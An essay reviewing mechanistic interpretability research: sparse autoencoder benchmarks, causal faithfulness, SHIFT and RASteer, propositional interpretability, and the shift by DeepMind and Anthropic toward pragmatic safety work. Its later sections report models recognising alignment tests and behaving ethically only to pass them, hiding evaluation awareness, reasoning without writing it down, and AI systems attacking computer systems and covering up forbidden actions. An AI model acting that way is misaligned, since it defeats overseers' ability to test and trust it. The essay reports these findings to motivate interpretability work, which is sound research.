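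Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of these tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, the bias test and a related test that removes features to disrupt one classifier without affecting others. With 500 features removed, scores on both fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. SAEs that recovered these features better tended to score worse on the bias test when it removed many features.

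The remaining tests are more repeatable, but most can't distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin compared four variants of one design, training each three times. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the variants reliably, and four of those measure reconstruction, which is itself a proxy. On nine scores, a different variant did best in each of the three rounds of training. Researchers who chose between similar designs from a single run may well have been responding to random variation. The most reliable test was a newer version of the one that identifies properties from a few features. It uses 113 datasets, while the original used 5.

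### Are causal explanations the most faithful?

Rai and colleagues suggest that mechanistic explanations may be the most faithful available because they come mostly from causal methods. One alternative, a model's own written reasoning, can misrepresent how the model reached an answer. However, some mechanistic techniques are not causal, including probes and the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a model into scores for possible next tokens.

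A causal test measures how much the output changes when a particular value replaces a component's activation on a particular prompt. It does not establish whether the effect would be similar on other prompts, whether another component could do the same job, or whether the researcher has described the component's role correctly. For example, incompatible explanations of the XOR network passed a causal test perfectly.

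MIB's results allow a rough check of the claim. Information flow routes makes no interventions and keeps a connection when one component's output closely resembles the next component's input. It found much less faithful circuits than EAP-IG. But EAP-IG has an advantage, because it estimates the effect of the same kind of replacement that the faithfulness score uses. On the model with the known circuit, information flow routes and EAP-IG with steps between inputs both scored 0.71. Patching each connection directly, the most strictly causal method, scored only 0.28, possibly because it was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples.

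An intervention can also create the effect it appears to reveal. In a debate that Méloux and colleagues describe, Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that some interventions may activate dormant pathways, which the model does not normally use. The output then changes as predicted, but the explanation describes the wrong mechanism. Wu and colleagues, defending DAS, replied in part that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. That is a good defence if those are the goals, but it doesn't show that the explanations are faithful.

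## What should explanations be useful for, and do other research agendas agree?

Rai and colleagues want more studies to demonstrate benefits such as better control of a model. They complain that most researchers add an application only as a further check on their explanation, try it on a toy task, and don't compare it rigorously with other methods. An application can support an explanation without being very useful. For example, if a researcher traces a mistake to one attention head and corrects it by weakening that head, the explanation was probably right, but a little extra training might have corrected the mistake more easily.

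### Removing a classifier's bias by hand

The application that the review praises most is SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). It is meant for classifiers that have learned the wrong cue. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. A classifier that detects only gender would get all of these right. Most remedies need labelled counterexamples, such as biographies of male nurses. SHIFT doesn't:

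1. The researchers find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's answers, using gradient estimates. The classifier ran on Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and this step produced 67 features.
2. A person looks at the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and decides whether it has anything to do with the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.
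3. They set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If they wish, they retrain the classifier on the same biased data. This restores some of the accuracy lost in the third step, and the classifier can't easily relearn the bias because the gender features are gone.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, worst of the four groups |
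|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An accuracy of 50% on gender is ideal, because the classifier's answer then carries no information about gender. SHIFT clearly outperformed concept bottleneck probing, which lets a classifier use only how closely a text matches a list of named concepts. With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data.

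Marks and colleagues also checked the human judgements by using the gender labels to pick the 55 features most responsible for the bias. Removing those features gave the same 88.5% accuracy on profession. Hardly any single neurons were interpretable, so nobody could judge which ones to remove, and removing 55 neurons chosen using the labels gave only 75.5%.

This is a good result, and it includes the comparison that Rai and colleagues find missing elsewhere. But the task has only two professions and one bias, which the researchers built into the data themselves. SHIFT is meant to work even when nobody knows the bias in advance. The experiment is a weak test of that because the people judging the features knew what to look for.

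SHIFT soon became a way to grade SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) scores an SAE by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

For SHIFT without retraining, the figures in the table give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. SAEBench includes a bias test of this kind, which Chanin advises researchers to drop. He objects to using it to rank SAEs, so his objection doesn't cast doubt on the original result.

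Researchers still use the same biographies. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares SHIFT with a simpler procedure, in which researchers train a sparse linear classifier on SAE features, rank the features by weight, and delete those related to gender. It also adds a plain linear probe on the same features, a baseline that Marks and colleagues left out. Because the comparison uses the same dataset, it doesn't address Rai and colleagues' complaint that researchers have tested applications like SHIFT in only a few domains.

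### Do the methods beat simpler ones?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAEs with simpler methods and was disappointed. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they had expected a probe that relies on a few readable SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of text than an ordinary probe, because it is less likely to depend on accidental patterns. They generally found otherwise. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had judged them by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Nanda and colleagues now think they would have learned much more from testing SAEs on tasks.

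Steering, or changing activations to push a model's output in some direction, has a similar problem. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tested whether various methods could make a model include a chosen concept in its answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changes activations, and SAEs were not competitive. The comparison is fair for anyone who wants a model to write about a particular subject, but it is less informative about cases where a prompt doesn't help, such as when researchers want to know how a model would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

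Rai and Yao, two of the review's authors, tried an application of their own. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) examines why language models that can write working programs still fail to close their parentheses. Given a line of code such as "print(str(str(str(123", a model should add four closing parentheses, which it can do with a single token. The study tested seven models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. All seven were always right when the code needed one or two parentheses, but the four GPT-2 models were always wrong when it needed four.

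To find out why, they converted each attention head's output into logits and checked which of the four possible tokens the head favoured. Most of the accurate heads were accurate for only one number of parentheses. But one head in CodeLlama-7b was right almost every time for all four numbers, while the full model averaged 96%. The model had a sound mechanism, but less reliable components sometimes outweighed it.

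Their remedy, RASteer, amplifies the reliable heads. It ranks heads first by how many of the four cases they handle with at least 70% accuracy, then by how consistently they promote the right token and no others. It then multiplies the output of the top heads by between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying ten heads raised accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. Amplifying up to 60 heads worked in every model except GPT-2 Small, which still failed on four parentheses.

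Amplifying 20 heads had small side effects. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, CodeLlama-7b fell from 30.48% to 29.87%, a loss of one problem, and Llama2-7b rose from 11.58% to 17.07%, a gain of nine. The method helped less with arithmetic. Pythia-6.9b improved from 14.41% to 34.66% on multiplication, but Llama3-8b gained only two points on addition, and GPT-2 XL stayed at zero.

As a baseline, they chose the heads to amplify from circuits found by activation patching. This did about as well as RASteer in models with over a billion parameters but failed in smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying the ten best RASteer heads gave about 100% accuracy on four parentheses. Adding five heads from the circuit that work on earlier tokens, and so can't affect the output directly, cut accuracy to 4%. A component can be essential to a computation but bad to amplify, so even a faithful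 circuit may be a poor guide to fixing a model.

Rai, Moran and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit. Their experiments also compare one interpretability method with another, but not with the obvious alternatives of fine-tuning the model or running a short program that counts parentheses. By the review's own standard, the method's practical value is therefore unproven. The study is more convincing as an explanation of the errors, since amplifying heads that lacked the right answer could hardly have raised a model's accuracy from 0% to 100%.

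### From concepts to propositions

RASteer and SHIFT deal with single tokens and concepts. Rai and colleagues also want researchers to decode whole propositions, such as "I oppose killing humans".

A list of active features leaves out how the features fit together. Suppose a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The list might contain Alice, Bob, Paris and Bangkok, but it would contain the same four if Alice and Bob swapped homes. Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that models link each person to the right place by adding matching vectors, called binding vectors, to the activations for both.

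Knowing which proposition a model represents is still not enough, because a model reading a villain's speech has to represent "I support killing humans" to follow the story. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose 2025 paper on propositional interpretability the review also cites, therefore wants researchers to recover propositional attitudes, which combine a proposition with the system's stance towards it, such as believing it or wanting it to be true. Researchers can use binding vectors to find who lives where according to the text, but not whether the model believes the text.

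*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that describes activations in whole sentences. It uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. This setup resembles an SAE, with text in place of the list of features.

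When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. That is much closer to what Chalmers has in mind than a feature labelled "test" would be. However, the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description could include plausible but false details as long as the second copy can still rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods, and other users of the technique would have to do the same.

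### Do explanations help people decide?

A sentence is also easier to use than a list of features for someone deciding whether to accept a model's answer. Rai and colleagues hope that mechanistic explanations will help human-AI teams where highlighting the important input words did not. They reason that highlighting shows which words mattered, while a mechanistic explanation shows what the model extracted from them and how that led to the answer.

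They give SHIFT as the notable example of such teamwork, but its team is of a different kind. In SHIFT, a person repairs a classifier once, and the test measures the classifier's accuracy afterwards. In most of the studies of highlighting, a person saw the AI's advice on each case and made the final decision, and researchers usually compared the team with the AI working alone. If the AI alone is right 90% of the time and the team 87% (invented figures), the person is making the results worse. To help, an explanation has to show the person when a particular answer is wrong, and knowing that a model has a feature for gender may not do that.

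Another possible reason highlighting failed is that people trust advice more when it comes with an explanation. In a 2021 study that the review cites, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct. If this is why highlighting failed, a deeper and more impressive explanation could make the problem worse. The review's argument depends on the assumption that shallow explanations were to blame, and SHIFT can't test that assumption because nobody in it had to accept or reject advice.

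### What other agendas ask for

The complaint about usefulness is common. Orgad and co-authors note that interpretability has a reputation for lacking practical impact, such as changes to models. Räuker and colleagues argued similarly in a 2023 survey, calling for benchmarks and for tools that engineers can use to find and fix faults. Bereska and Gavves, in a 2024 survey centred on AI safety, ask for clearer concepts, common standards and methods that scale.

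The broadest agenda is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which has more than 20 authors from AI companies, universities and non-profit organisations. It divides the open problems into three groups: methods and foundations, applications, and the field's relation to society, including governance.

| Problem | Place in the review's 2025 list | Other agendas that stress it |
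|---|---|---|
| Scaling the methods | Under techniques | Bereska and Gavves |
| Automation | Own heading | Bereska and Gavves; Sharkey and colleagues |
| Benchmarks and standards | Own heading | Räuker and colleagues; Bereska and Gavves |
| Practical use | Own heading | Räuker and colleagues; Sharkey and colleagues |
| Conceptual foundations | No heading | Bereska and Gavves; Sharkey and colleagues |
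| Governance | No heading | Sharkey and colleagues |

The headings on propositions and human-AI teams are the most distinctive part of the review's list. Its largest omission is probably conceptual foundations. The review defines a feature as an input property that a human can understand, so if a model uses properties that no human would recognise, it is hard to say what an SAE has missed. Rai and colleagues come closest to this problem when they ask whether models store features as directions. The review also leaves out governance. That omission is easier to defend in a guide for new researchers, although someone will have to decide whether a regulator or a company should rely on an interpretability audit.

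### Two laboratories change course

Nanda, Conmy and Chughtai, who helped write the Sharkey paper, later helped write the Google DeepMind post of December 2025, in which the team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering of networks as its goal. The team now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, prefers the simplest method that works, and uses proxy tasks to measure its progress. A proxy task has an objective result, and success at it should make researchers more confident that they are getting closer to the real goal.

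Nanda and colleagues give an example in which researchers discovered, without a full account of the model, that a test result was misleading. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers subtracted a vector that represented awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda stressed that this simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

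Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved from a long-term plan to understand models fully towards research likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models reason more without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and they can't wait for a complete theory of neural networks.

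The main argument for full reverse engineering is that it could reveal dangers nobody has thought of. A researcher must suspect that a model is aware of being tested before they can subtract that awareness. Marks and colleagues made this point in 2024 about methods that start from a chosen concept, which require researchers to know in advance what to look for. A complete description of a model would also include what they had not suspected. Nanda and colleagues accept that such a description might be possible with more time and investment, but they think it is still far out of reach.

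A commenter on their post objected to choosing research by its expected payoff, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh argues that researchers have to choose between understanding the machine and improving a score. DeepMind's experience with SAEs lends this some support, because reconstruction accuracy was also a measurable target, and the team pursued it for months without learning whether SAEs were useful. A proxy task closer to a real use should be less misleading, but it can only test for problems that its designers had in mind. Lindsey's team still does some open-ended research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.
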